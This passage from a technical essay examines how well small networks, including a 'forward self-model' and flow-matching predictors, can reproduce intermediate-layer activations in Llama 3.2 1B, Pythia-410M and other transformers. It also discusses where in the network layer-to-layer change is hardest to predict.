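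The forward self-model is at least a third as large as the layer it imitates. It is 2.1% of the size of Llama 3.2 1B, and each of that model's 16 layers can contain at most a sixteenth of the parameters, or 6.25%.

Its predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.937 with the real activations at layer 8. Copying layer 7 might do just as well. The earlier estimate for perpendicular additions of equal length puts the similarity between layers 7 and 8 at

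$$\sqrt{7/8} \approx 0.935.$$

This is a rough estimate. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) measured similarities of more than 95% between some neighbouring later layers, which copying the previous layer would match without any training. The developers publish no figure for copying from layer 7, although it would take only a few minutes to compute.

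The developers also put the predictions back into Llama 3.2 1B and report 74% "KL recovery". This presumably means that the predictions disturb the output 74% less than some baseline does, but the published description does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is leaving layer 8 out, the forward self-model reproduces about three-quarters of that layer's contribution to the output, which would be a strong result. If it is setting the activations to zero, simply copying the previous layer's activations might recover a large share. The baseline is also unspecified for their smaller example, which imitates the second layer of a four-layer GPT-2 with a similarity of 0.972 and 94% KL recovery.

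Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Flow Transformer*, did compare their predictor with copying. They used flow matching, as GLP does, but started from an earlier layer's activation instead of noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_m + t\,x_n.$$

The network learns the velocity $x_n - x_m$ that takes each token from layer $m$ to layer $n$. A single trained layer with attention then replaces the block of layers between them. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 24-layer Pythia-410M by measuring the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output after the replacement.

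| Change to Pythia-410M | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| Two layers skipped | 0.529 |
| Three layers skipped | 0.932 |
| Block of layers replaced, standard flow matching | 0.407 |
| 12 layers replaced, improved training | 0.736 |

The block in the third row is 6 layers in the abstract but 12 in the introduction. Six is more likely, because otherwise the improved method would have done worse than the one it improves on. One trained layer could therefore replace 12 layers with less damage than skipping three.

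Standard flow matching has trouble here because the straight paths of different tokens can cross. Where they cross, the network receives nearly the same input for two different velocities and learns their average, which leads to neither destination. The improved version takes three steps during training and computes the loss only at the end point, so the paths can bend around each other.

This flow model produces a single output for each text rather than a distribution, so it is not a generative model of activations. Its results still suggest that a small network can learn much of what the middle layers do, provided it has access to the other tokens.

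### Where the change is hardest to predict

Neither Sarfati and colleagues nor Poduval and colleagues report how much of the change between neighbouring layers is linear. Their scores include everything the residual stream carries forward, so a linear map could explain nearly all of the next activation but very little of the change. Fitting the map to the change, $u_{\ell+1}$, instead of the full activation, $x_{\ell+1}$, would answer this question without new data.

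There is better evidence about where in the network prediction is difficult. Wu and colleagues took 256 tokens and matched their activations at an early layer with those at a later one, choosing the pairs to minimize the total distance. In Pythia-410M, this paired 53% of the tokens with a different token between layers 0 and 6, but every token with itself between layers 6 and 18. The early layers therefore rearrange tokens relative to each other, while the middle ones mostly preserve the arrangement over twice as many layers. With only 256 tokens the activations lie far apart, so a larger sample might reveal some rearrangement in the middle layers too.

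The errors of Sarfati and colleagues' linear map also differed from what the formula predicts in the first few layers of every model they tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the errors at the last layer were much larger than predicted. Other researchers had mostly assumed that the last layer behaves differently when they left it out of their comparisons, and this result measures the difference directly for Llama 3.2 1B.

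Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have altered the outermost layers. They recorded only the last token of each piece, so massive activations on the first token cannot be the cause. Another possible cause is that the last layer prepares the token scores, but GPT-2 medium's last layer does this too and fits the pattern.

A step-by-step diffusion model would therefore need most of its capacity at the two ends of the transformer. Luo and colleagues' shared GLP could be a starting point if it took the previous layer's activation as an extra input and learned to predict what the next layer adds to it, instead of the whole vector. At 20 denoising steps per layer, generating one token's activations across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B would take 320 passes through the diffusion model.

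In Gemma-2-9B, the loss rose by only 0.026 to 0.058 when each ReSAE received activations from the untouched source model, but by 0.743 to 1.093 when each received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. A diffusion model that generates 16 layers in sequence would also build each layer on its own earlier errors, so testing every step on real activations could greatly overstate the quality of the paths it generates.
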